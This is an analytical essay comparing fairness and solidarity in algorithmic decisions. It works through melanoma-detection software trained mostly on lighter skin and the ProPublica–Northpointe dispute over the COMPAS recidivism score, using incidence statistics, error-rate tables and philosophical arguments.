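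If solidarity means mutual support, it matters whether the people who would bear the cost share a bond with the person they would support. If that bond is membership of a health service that residents fund together, the cleaner shares it but the businessman doesn't. Residents might still owe him equal treatment, but as a matter of fairness rather than solidarity.

The bond can be looser than that. Gregers and colleagues describe another part of Copenhagen's response to cardiac arrest, in which any adult can volunteer through a phone app to help someone nearby. When the dispatch centre suspects an arrest, it can alert the 20 nearest volunteers, of whom five or six usually accept. Most of those who accept fetch a defibrillator on the way, and the others go straight to the patient to help with resuscitation. More than 135,000 people have signed up across Denmark. The centre chooses volunteers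 by how close they are, so a visitor in a hotel can get the same help as the resident next door.

These volunteers show solidarity as mutual support by accepting a burden for a stranger, and the only bond this requires is being nearby. But the centre alerts them only when it suspects a cardiac arrest. If the dispatcher can't understand the businessman's wife and the software raises no alert, volunteers near the hotel who would have come to help him won't know he needs it.

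## When do they recommend different actions?

Fairness and solidarity can recommend different actions when a system works worst for people who need it less than others do. Under fairness, a gap in service is acceptable if it matches the gap in need, but solidarity as priority requires closing it. Brusseau's example is German software that helps dermatologists find skin cancer. It works better on lighter skin, and people with lighter skin are much more likely to get the cancer.

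### The German software

The software, exAID, comes from a team led by Andreas Dengel at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It adds to existing systems for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. These systems use an image from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, to estimate how likely a mole is to be cancerous. exAID explains the estimate in terms dermatologists already know. It measures how strongly the mole shows signs from a standard checklist, such as irregular dots or a bluish-white veil, describes them in a short text and highlights where they appear.

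*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* reports an assessment of the prototype by 35 experts, who met its designers in three online workshops. Nobody had yet run a clinical trial. The prototype's model had been trained on a few public image collections that contained no images of darker skin, so the experts considered it suitable only for people with Fitzpatrick skin types I to III.

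The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types. *CAMEO* (2026) describes type I as very light skin that always burns in the sun and never tans, and type VI as deeply pigmented brown or black skin that never burns. AI researchers often use the scale to record skin tone, but *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that it was meant to classify sensitivity to sunlight.

### The argument from unequal risk

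According to the assessment, melanoma is 20 to 30 times rarer in the Black population than in the white population. The experts contrasted exAID with a commercial tool that predicts which patients have complex health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, so the tool treated people with equal needs unequally. The two groups' needs differ for melanoma, so a tool that works better for the people at higher risk could be fair.

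Brusseau, who belonged to the group, puts it more strongly: "technical bias is not an obstacle to ethical fairness, it is ethical fairness." On this view, fair-minded engineers should carry on as before and leave the gap open. Engineers moved by solidarity should work on darker skin until the gap closes, even if care gets worse overall. (At the extreme, they would withhold the software until it served everyone equally.)

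The ratio itself is about right for the United States. The assessment cites Culp and Lunsford (2019). Their paper, *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, gives no ratio but reports 1.0 new case a year per 100,000 people in that group. CancerNetwork's *Report Provides Latest Incidence and Survival Statistics for Melanoma* gives a rate of 27 for non-Hispanic white Americans.

Brusseau suggests measuring the effort each group gets by counting training images. Suppose a team can collect 10,400 images for two groups of equal size, and melanoma is 25 times as common in the lighter-skinned group. The case numbers in this table are invented.

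| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Melanomas a year | 2,500 | 100 |
| Images under proportional fairness | 10,000 | 400 |
| Images per melanoma | 4 | 4 |
| Images under equal representation | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Images per melanoma | about 2 | 52 |

Proportional fairness gives each group the same number of images per case. Equal representation, which Brusseau associates with solidarity, gives each group the same total number of images, about 1,733 for each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

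The proportional split varies by location. In *Geographic and population disparities in cutaneous melanoma in the United States*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that melanoma was 13.7 times as common among white as among Black residents in Oklahoma, and 33.8 times as common in South Carolina. By the same arithmetic, about 710 of the 10,400 images would show darker skin in Oklahoma, and about 300 in South Carolina.

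The split also depends on group size if the team allocates images by the number of cases rather than by each person's risk. If the lighter-skinned population were six times as large, darker skin would get only 69 images. Brusseau refers to risk, which avoids this problem.

The real training images included no darker skin, so they matched neither split. A standard public collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia probably includes none either. When Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues examined it in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023), two computer methods for estimating skin tone agreed on only eight images of darker skin, and a dermatologist thought even those were probably of type III or lighter. At a ratio of 25 to 1, a proportional collection of that size would have about 385 images of darker skin. So even on Brusseau's account of fairness,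 the engineers should not have carried on as before.

### Which need counts?

In this argument, need means the risk of getting melanoma. Other measures of need give different answers, and the assessment itself includes two facts that complicate the argument. One is that mortality is higher among Black people, which is true among melanoma patients but not in the whole population. SEER's *Melanoma of the Skin (Invasive)*, a table from the national cancer statistics programme, gives the US death rate from melanoma in 2011–2015 as 3.3 per 100,000 for non-Hispanic white people and 0.4 for Black people. White Americans were about eight times as likely to die of melanoma because they are much more likely to get it.

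Among people who already have melanoma, the order reverses. Culp and Lunsford found that five-year survival, relative to the general population, was 66.2% for Black patients and 90.1% for white patients. AIM at Melanoma's *Facts & Statistics* reproduces later American Cancer Society figures of 70% and 95%.

Late diagnosis is part of the reason. Doctors found 55% of melanomas in Black patients before the cancer had spread, compared with 78% in white patients. Black patients are also more likely to have acral melanoma, a type with poor survival that appears on the palms or soles or under the nails.

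The other complication is overdiagnosis, the correct diagnosis of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. According to the assessment, overdiagnosis of melanoma is most common among the richest and best-educated people, so it may account for some of the difference in incidence. *Incidence and mortality trends of primary cutaneous melanoma* cites US overdiagnosis estimates for 2018 of 49.7% in white men and 64.6% in white women. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies that found estimates from 29% to 60%.

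If half of all melanomas in lighter-skinned people were overdiagnosed and none in darker-skinned people were, the ratio would fall from 25:1 to 12.5:1. The true correction is probably smaller, because *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* suggests that some diagnoses in other groups may be overdiagnosis too. Overdiagnosis therefore weakens the argument from incidence but doesn't refute it.

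This table shows the 10,400 images divided in proportion to each measure of need. The last two rows use the US figures by race, which only roughly matches skin tone.

| Measure of need | Ratio, lighter to darker | Images of lighter skin | Images of darker skin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Getting melanoma | 25 : 1 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Getting melanoma, with half of lighter-skinned cases removed as overdiagnosis | 12.5 : 1 | 9,630 | 770 |
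| Dying of melanoma, in the whole population | 8.3 : 1 | 9,280 | 1,120 |
| Dying within five years of a diagnosis | 1 : 3.4 | 2,360 | 8,040 |

In the last row, fairness requires even more images of darker skin than equal representation would. Someone applying Aristotle's rule could therefore recommend anywhere from 400 to more than 8,000 images of darker skin, depending on what they mean by need.

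A better measure for a detection system might be how much a patient could gain from earlier detection. Culp and Lunsford's figures imply that if doctors found every melanoma before it spread, and patients then did as well as patients diagnosed at that stage do now, five-year survival would rise by about 20 percentage points for Black patients and 7 for white patients. These estimates are optimistic, partly because cancers found early include harmless ones, but they suggest that the average Black patient has more to gain.

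Extra detection may even do harm. The panel's specialists in evidence-based medicine argued that there was not yet good evidence that melanoma screening saves lives, and that it would certainly increase overdiagnosis. The dermatologists replied that removing a mole is a small harm compared with missing a cancer that spreads. If the evidence-based medicine specialists are right, a team that puts nearly all its effort into lighter skin may mostly find more cancers that needed no treatment.

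The assessment left open whether the bias was fair, but its population health experts wanted the training images to cover the full range of skin tones. As a separate aim, they wanted the project to reduce missed diagnoses in non-white patients.

### Populations or patients?

The argument also depends on the comparison group. Brusseau compares all people with lighter skin to all people with darker skin, and most people in both groups will never have melanoma. Comparing only people who already have it gives a different result. Two patients with equally dangerous melanomas have the same need for detection, whatever their skin colour, so fairness requires the system to have the same sensitivity for both.

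Suppose a million people with lighter skin have 250 melanomas a year and a million people with darker skin have 10, and the system detects 90% of the melanomas in the first group and 60% in the second.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Melanomas a year | 250 | 10 |
| Detected | 225 | 6 |
| Missed | 25 | 4 |
| A patient's chance of being missed | 10% | 40% |

The system misses more lighter-skinned patients in total, which might matter most to a health minister with a limited budget. But each darker-skinned patient is four times as likely to be missed. On Broome's account, this disparity is a matter of fairness because claims belong to individuals. A lower incidence of melanoma in a group means that fewer people have a claim to detection, but it doesn't weaken any one patient's claim.

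Brusseau applies the ratio of 25 to 1 to images. Nobody proposes applying it to sensitivity, which would be absurd. If the system detected 90% of melanomas on lighter skin, the proportional rate for darker skin would be 3.6%. But patients need images only as a means to detection, so a fair division of images can still leave them with an unfair system.

A defender of the argument could reply that when the team collects its images, nobody knows who will get melanoma. Everyone has only a risk at that point, and people at higher risk may have stronger claims to protection. This reply makes sense for services healthy people use, such as screening appointments. It is less convincing for training images, which matter only once somebody has a suspicious mole.

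Equal sensitivity could be expensive, since the team might need many more images per case for darker skin. In Broome's theory, this expense is a reason to weigh fairness against the other good the money could do, but it doesn't make the gap fair.

### What is left of the difference

If we compare patients with equal needs, fairness and solidarity both favour improving the software for darker skin, as both favoured adding languages in Copenhagen. The skin cancer case is therefore a weaker example of a conflict than Brusseau suggests.

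The two principles can still recommend different actions. Suppose a clinic has 260 screening appointments for two groups of equal size, one of which has 25 times the risk of melanoma. If claims are proportional to risk, fairness gives 250 appointments to the higher-risk group and 10 to the other. Solidarity as priority gives appointments first to people who rarely see a doctor, even if their risk is low.

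Fairness and solidarity also recommend different actions when a badly served group needs the service less on every measure. An app might estimate from a photograph how long someone can safely sunbathe before burning, but be less accurate for type VI skin on the Fitzpatrick scale. Type VI skin by definition never burns, so the difference in accuracy is acceptable under fairness. Solidarity as priority would still require putting these users first if "those who have least" means those who get least from the app. Few people would see much point in that, which suggests that solidarity also needs some account of what people need.

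### Do more images mean better detection?

Brusseau's proposal assumes that a group's share of the training images affects how well the software works for that group. He acknowledges that adjusting image counts helps only "to the extent that training data correlates with model performance." Several studies suggest that this correlation is weak.

*Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarises a 2021 study by Aggarwal that trained models on two sets of images, one of lighter skin (types I to III) and one of darker skin (types IV to VI). Each set had 150 images of two skin cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The models trained on lighter skin were better at telling the two cancers apart, with higher sensitivity and predictive value. Using the same number of images did not make the models perform equally well, though one small study can't show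 why.

The choice of diseases may matter more than the number of images. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four image models, adding only a simple classifier to each. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly in each category, averaged across categories. A model trained on skin cancer images scored 0.62 on the kinds of lesion it was trained on, but 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections. The drop was large, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks had different categories.

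They also found that a model already trained on dermatology images needed few new examples. With ten labelled images per category, it scored 0.41, slightly more than the 0.36 it reached with the full training set. If that holds for melanoma, a team could improve detection on darker skin substantially with far fewer than 5,200 images, provided it started with a suitable model and chose the right images.

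That choice is important because of acral melanoma, which occurs in places such as the soles of the feet and under the nails. Culp and Lunsford report that it accounted for 46% of melanomas whose type was specified in Black patients and 2% in white patients. A team could collect thousands of images of moles on dark arms and backs and still build a system that misses melanomas on the soles. exAID's training data included no images of nails, so it had gaps in the parts of the body it covered as well as in skin tone.

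### Dermatology AI across skin tones in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies find that dermatology AI works less well on darker skin, but they disagree about how much less. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined results from 18 studies. In the six that reported results by skin tone, the chance that a system rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random harmless lesion was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). A system that guesses would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

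Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, they report that it was significantly worse at recognising melanoma on skin types III to VI than on types I and II. It missed more melanomas and raised more false alarms.

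*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested four smartphone apps, including ChatGPT, on 102 images divided equally among three ranges of skin tone. Half the images showed cancers. The apps performed badly in all three groups.

| Fitzpatrick types | Correct diagnoses | Cancers recognised as malignant |
|---|---:|---:|
| I–II | 25.0% | 42.7% |
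| III–IV | 22.1% | 55.9% |
| V–VI | 18.4% | 41.2% |

The apps' share of correct diagnoses fell as skin got darker. They recognised the most cancers on medium skin, but the differences in cancer recognition between skin tones were not statistically significant. The apps missed more than half of all cancers, so closing the gap between their users would not help much.

A system can do worst on the lightest skin rather than the darkest. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compared three models on 3,333 cases. SkinGPT-R1, the model it introduces, scored lowest on type I (the lightest), at 41.4%. The other two, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, scored lowest on type VI (the darkest), at 28.1% and 9.8% respectively.

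Kunwor and colleagues found similarly mixed results across skin tones in 656 images with broadly similar diagnoses in each group. The gap between a model's best and worst groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. The cancer-trained model did worst on the lightest skin, and a general-purpose image model did worst on the darkest. With only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone could produce some gap.

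A fairness audit could reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on the method used to estimate skin tone. Kalb and colleagues ran one classifier on one set of test images and sorted its answers by skin tone, which they estimated in three ways. With one method, accuracy fell as skin got darker over most of the range, and with another it tended to rise.

The largest body of data from routine care is on DERM, software that some British hospitals use to sort urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology, reviewed it in 2025. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that DERM's sensitivity for cancer is 97%, based on 27,747 lesions. But people with black or brown skin accounted for only about 3% of all the data collected, according to NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin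 lesions*.

DERM had missed no cancers in people with skin types V and VI, but there may have been very few cancers in that group. If there were ten, for example, detecting all of them would still be consistent with a true sensitivity as low as about 74%. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) therefore lists accuracy on black and brown skin as an essential gap in the evidence. Until the company provides this evidence, a health professional must also check the lesions of people with these skin types. The plan allows three years to collect the data.

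NICE, like the German assessment, says high-risk skin cancers are 20 to 30 times more common in white people than in other ethnic groups. It uses this to explain why data on darker skin is scarce, not as a reason to accept worse detection. The extra check gives more professional time to patients for whom the software's accuracy is least certain. Fairness can justify the check as a way to give people with cancer an equal chance of detection, and solidarity can justify it as help for those the software may serve worst. DERM is not suitable for lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common in Black and Asian patients, so these lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist.

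## Was the COMPAS dispute about fairness or solidarity?

The COMPAS dispute was mainly about fairness, but the two sides disagreed about which defendants were equals. COMPAS is a score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. Brusseau reads the dispute differently, with Northpointe standing for fairness and ProPublica for solidarity.

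### How courts used the score

COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the score comes from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. One asks whether a parent ever went to prison, and another how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None asks about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company keeps its exact calculations secret.

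Broward County in Florida adopted the score in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, because its jails were overcrowded. Judges in some other places also saw it at sentencing. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, agreed to a plea deal under which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at his scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After one of Northpointe's founders testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months.

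A high COMPAS score does not by itself send anyone to jail. The judge who oversaw most release hearings in Broward County told ProPublica that he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, and noted that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay bail.

### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

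ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. This table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "flagged" means a score of 5 or more.

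| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the false positive rates. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805, or 45%. The rate for white defendants was about half that. COMPAS also missed 48% of white reoffenders but only 28% of Black reoffenders.

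Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. About 60% of flagged defendants reoffended, whatever their race. The company said the difference in errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

The two measures are easy to confuse. In its rejoinder, ProPublica itself described the 45% as the share of flagged Black defendants whom COMPAS got wrong. That share was 37%, and for white defendants it was slightly higher, at 41%.

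Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that counting only high scores increases the disparity, making the false positive rate for Black defendants three times the rate for white defendants.

The exact figures are less certain than the table suggests. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, citing FBI figures that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, both sides' comparisons were skewed, because they counted people who reoffended without being caught as not having reoffended.

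### Why both measures could not be equal

Chouldechova shows that no score could have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV the predictive value. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The formula follows from how the rates are defined. Multiplying *p* by sensitivity gives the share of the group that the score flags correctly. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share it flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − *p* turns this into a share of the people who do not reoffend.

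Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of Group A reoffends and 40% of Group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 27% |

In each group, the score wrongly flags two people for every three it flags correctly. Group A has more reoffenders to flag, so it also gets more wrong flags, spread over fewer non-reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never wrongly flags anyone.

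In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 0.6 for both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%. That gap of 16 percentage points is most of the 21-point gap ProPublica found, so Northpointe was largely right that the gap came from the difference in reoffending rates.

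Chouldechova considers three ways to adjust such a score. The first two keep the predictive values equal. Equalising the false positive rates as well would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%, while missing the same share of reoffenders in both groups would leave the false positive rates unequal. The third lets the predictive values differ, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group, and Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be best.

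ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova tried something like this on the Broward data. Once the scores were wrong equally often for both groups, their predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

But the rise would also remove flags from some people who reoffended. If the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to 23%, ProPublica's counts imply that just over 800 of them would no longer be flagged, including about 380 who did not reoffend and about 430 who did.

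### Brusseau's reading

Brusseau sees COMPAS as a straightforward use of Aristotle's rule. Defendants who are equally likely to reoffend get the same score whatever their race, and defendants who are more likely to reoffend get a higher one.

On this reading, ProPublica starts with the worst off, the people a court jails although they would not have reoffended. Black defendants are in this position more often than white defendants. To help them, courts would release Black defendants whom COMPAS rates as likely to reoffend, until the false positive rate for Black defendants falls to the rate for white defendants. Brusseau calls this "blatantly unfair, but also exemplary solidarity". It is unfair because courts would treat a Black and a white defendant with the same criminal profile differently, and it is solidarity because it gives an advantage to the disadvantaged.

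ProPublica did not propose this remedy in the articles discussed here. *Machine Bias* documents the gap, but neither it nor the replies to Northpointe say whom courts should release. ProPublica came closest when it reported on Chouldechova's adjusted scores and similar work by other researchers, which suggested that developers could revise such formulas. Brusseau's remedy resembles Chouldechova's option of separate cutoffs, but he credits it to ProPublica.

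Brusseau's other evidence is a sentence saying that due process exists to protect people from false accusations. He attributes it to ProPublica, which was quoting Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland. The sentence also does not fit solidarity well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that in US constitutional law, due process covers whether the state treats a person as it should, while equal protection covers whether it treats that person as well as others. A person's right not to be falsely accused does not depend on how anyone else fares, or on being among the worst off.

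Citron then complained that the errors were "skewed against a subordinated group". This complaint supports Brusseau better, but it can equally be about fairness.

### ProPublica's complaint as a matter of fairness

If what matters is whether a person goes on to reoffend, then defendants who did not reoffend are equals too, and COMPAS treated them unequally. Among these defendants in Broward County, it flagged 45% of the 1,795 who were Black and 23% of the 1,488 who were white. On this view, ProPublica's complaint follows from Aristotle's rule that equals should be treated equally, without any appeal to solidarity.

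The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the maxim "treat like cases alike". It can mean that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, which supports Northpointe, or that people who behave alike should get the same score, which supports ProPublica. The two sides used different comparison groups.

A defender of Northpointe could object that when COMPAS produces a score, nobody knows who will reoffend. A court can treat people alike only based on the evidence it has, and on that evidence many of the 805 Black defendants looked riskier than other people who did not reoffend.

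A jury in a criminal trial doesn't know who is innocent either, yet innocent people have equal claims not to go to prison. Suppose courts convicted 45% of innocent Black defendants and 23% of innocent white defendants, but guilty verdicts were equally reliable for both groups. Many people would call that unfair, even if the evidence had looked worse for the Black defendants.

Differences in criminal record and age explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. This makes it harder to attribute the gap solely to other differences between the two groups of non-reoffenders. It does not prove that race itself affected the scores, because the result depends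 on how the adjustment handles age, among other things.

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Sune Holm uses Broome's account of fairness to argue that many of the conflicting measures apply the same principle, that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. On this view, the measures differ only over what gives someone a claim, so Northpointe and ProPublica could agree about what fairness is and still disagree about COMPAS.

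Castro (2023) replies in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle concerns the chances of individuals, whereas these measures only compare ratios in populations. A false positive rate of 25% might mean that each of 100 people has a one in four chance of a wrong flag, or that 25 of them are certain to get one and the other 75 are certain not to. Two groups could have the same rate while their members had very different chances, so equal rates do not guarantee fairness to individuals. This objection applies equally to Northpointe's measure, which is also a ratio. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro rejects Holm's version but still thinks that Broome's theory can help with such problems.

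Levelling down gives a further reason to think that ProPublica's measure belongs to fairness. A court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 318 more white defendants. This would remove the disparity ProPublica complained about but help nobody, so solidarity as priority would give no reason to do it. Levelling down can also satisfy Broome's comparative fairness. Even Brusseau describes the aim of the remedy in terms of proportion, as ensuring that "no one racial group suffers disproportionately".

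### What solidarity would ask of a court

Under solidarity as priority, a court would attend first to the defendants who have least, who may not be the ones COMPAS wrongly flagged. *Machine Bias* describes two teenage girls in Broward County who picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman shouted. The judge raised the bail for each girl from a recommended $0 to $1,000, and they spent two nights in jail. A court guided by priority might begin with defendants who can't afford bail, including white defendants and people who will go on to reoffend.

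It might also use COMPAS for a different purpose. The software assesses nearly two dozen needs as well as risk, including drug use, social isolation and unstable housing. If a high score led to a place in a treatment programme, a wrong flag could be a benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sandra Mayson and David Grant for the point that extra false positives for Black people seem unfair when the consequence is prison but not when it is help. (Wrong flags would still waste places. One Californian judge told ProPublica that it was "foolish" to fill a scarce treatment place with someone who didn't need it.)

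Solidarity as mutual support would require the public to accept some risk, because releasing more people means that some residents will become victims of crimes that detention would have prevented. Residents might accept that risk for defendants they regard as members of their own community, but the false positive rate does not measure whether they do.

### Should error rates be equal?

Philosophers who reject equal error rates usually argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden thinks only one of the proposed statistical measures is necessary for fairness: in each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend must match the risk that the score represents. Otherwise a judge who sees the same score for two defendants has stronger evidence against one than the other. Lily Hu replies that, unless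 its predictions are perfect, a score that meets this condition for Black and white defendants can still fail it for other groups those people belong to.

Benjamin Eva makes the related proposal that the average score in each group should follow the rate at which its members reoffend. Eva finds it intuitively unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport security. Most people think it is fair to scan everyone's bags, even though some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden.

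*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that it is not unfair in hiring for a score to mean different things for two groups, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. It favours bringing judgements about algorithms into line with those about ordinary job discrimination. This counts against Hedden, provided people see nothing unfair in the hiring case.

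Supporters of equal error rates are more concerned with who is harmed by mistakes. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who proposed such a standard with Moritz Hardt and Eric Price, told ProPublica that without it one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they treat the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence of this. In the Broward data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it wrongly cleared, compared with about three white defendants for every four.

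Deborah Hellman thinks that a difference between racial groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but does not establish it, because the ratio also depends on how many people in each group reoffend. A court could weigh the harm of jailing a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one in the same way for every race and still produce different ratios. Robert Long would compare the harms directly and set a different cutoff for each group if the same mistake does more harm to one of them.

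Other philosophers treat disadvantage as relevant to fairness. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. Grant points out that poor people have more trouble showing that they are good risks, because living in a poor neighbourhood itself counts against them. These arguments come closest to the concern for the worst off that Brusseau finds in ProPublica, but Lazar, Stone and Grant present them as arguments about fairness.

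In a talk, Jon Kleinberg described an awkward consequence of equalising error rates in medicine. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a good test may produce many more false alarms for them. Equalising the false alarms could mean raising a man's estimated risk above what the evidence supports, just because he is a man. This hardly seems fairer to women, who would have as many false alarms as before. The example is a stronger objection to adding errors for one group than to reducing them for the other.

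Separate cutoffs may also be illegal. The Marshall Project's *Can Racist Algorithms Be Fixed* (2019) reports that Julian Adler of the Center for Court Innovation considered it unworkable, and probably unconstitutional, for a score's meaning to depend on race. A court that could use separate cutoffs would still have to decide how finely to divide people. Chouldechova (2016), an earlier version of the paper on COMPAS, notes that equal false positive rates overall may hide differences among defendants with similar criminal records.

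### Brusseau's later argument from group size

In a later paper, *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, Brusseau is much harsher about ProPublica and no longer mentions solidarity. He argues that researchers should abandon statistical fairness, by which he means using statistics to produce definitions of fairness, and delete their work on it. In 2021 he thought neither side of the COMPAS dispute was intrinsically right or wrong, but in the later paper he calls ProPublica's reasoning an error and a "sleight-of-hand trick".

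Brusseau argues that ProPublica failed to account for group size. By his account, COMPAS was wrong about twice as many Black defendants as white ones, but it was also right about twice as many, because the high-risk group contained twice as many Black defendants. A larger group will naturally have more correct and more incorrect predictions. He compares this to data engineering jobs, for which far more men than women apply. Employers wrongly reject more men, so by ProPublica's logic, he argues, hiring in computer science is unfair to men.

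This objection would work against a comparison of error counts, but ProPublica compared false positive rates, which group size alone doesn't change. If the white group in Broward County had been as large as the Black group, with everything else in proportion, COMPAS would have wrongly flagged about 526 white defendants instead of 349. About 2,241 white defendants would not have reoffended, instead of 1,488, so the rate would still have been 23%.

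The hiring example fails for the same reason. Suppose 200 qualified men and 50 qualified women apply, and the employer wrongly rejects 40 of the men and 10 of the women. Four times as many men as women are wrongly rejected, but the error rate is 20% for both groups, so ProPublica's measure would show no disparity.

Brusseau also repeats ProPublica's mistake, writing that among defendants labeled high-risk, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be mislabeled. The table shows that they were slightly less likely to be mislabeled.

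The argument would be better if it used the share of each group that COMPAS flagged, which was 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. A score that flags more of a group will usually also flag a larger share of its members who don't reoffend. This repeats Northpointe's point about reoffending rates, which ProPublica had already accepted as "true, but not the whole story". It explains why the false positive rates differ, but people can still disagree about whether the difference is fair.

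Brusseau also argues, regardless of group size, that judging COMPAS from the defendant's point of view leaves out the people whom released defendants go on to rob or assault. The concern is real, since the 430 or so reoffenders would no longer be flagged under equal error rates. But it is a reason to consider both kinds of error, which ProPublica reported, and not a reason to stop measuring them.

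Brusseau would have software check every person against every other for inconsistent treatment, instead of comparing groups. He adds that an algorithm that is always wrong could be perfectly fair, as long as it is consistent. But the software would still need a rule for which people count as alike. Matching defendants by criminal record would tend to favour Northpointe, while matching them by what they did after release would tend to favour ProPublica.

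In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) is also sceptical of statistical measures, but for a different reason. He thinks error rates are worth checking as a sign that something may be wrong with the wider system, but that equal rates should not be the goal. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, and a defendant could object to that without comparing himself to anyone.

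## Is priority for the worst off solidarity, or a kind of fairness?

Philosophers disagree about whether priority for the worst off is solidarity or a kind of fairness. Brusseau calls it solidarity and treats it as separate from fairness. John Rawls (1968), in *Distributive Justice*, defends a similar rule as part of a theory called "justice as fairness". Others think solidarity is a relationship between people, not a rule about who gets what. If this priority is a kind of fairness, engineers who argue over how many images of darker skin to collect may be arguing about two kinds of fairness.

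### Brusseau's case for separate principles

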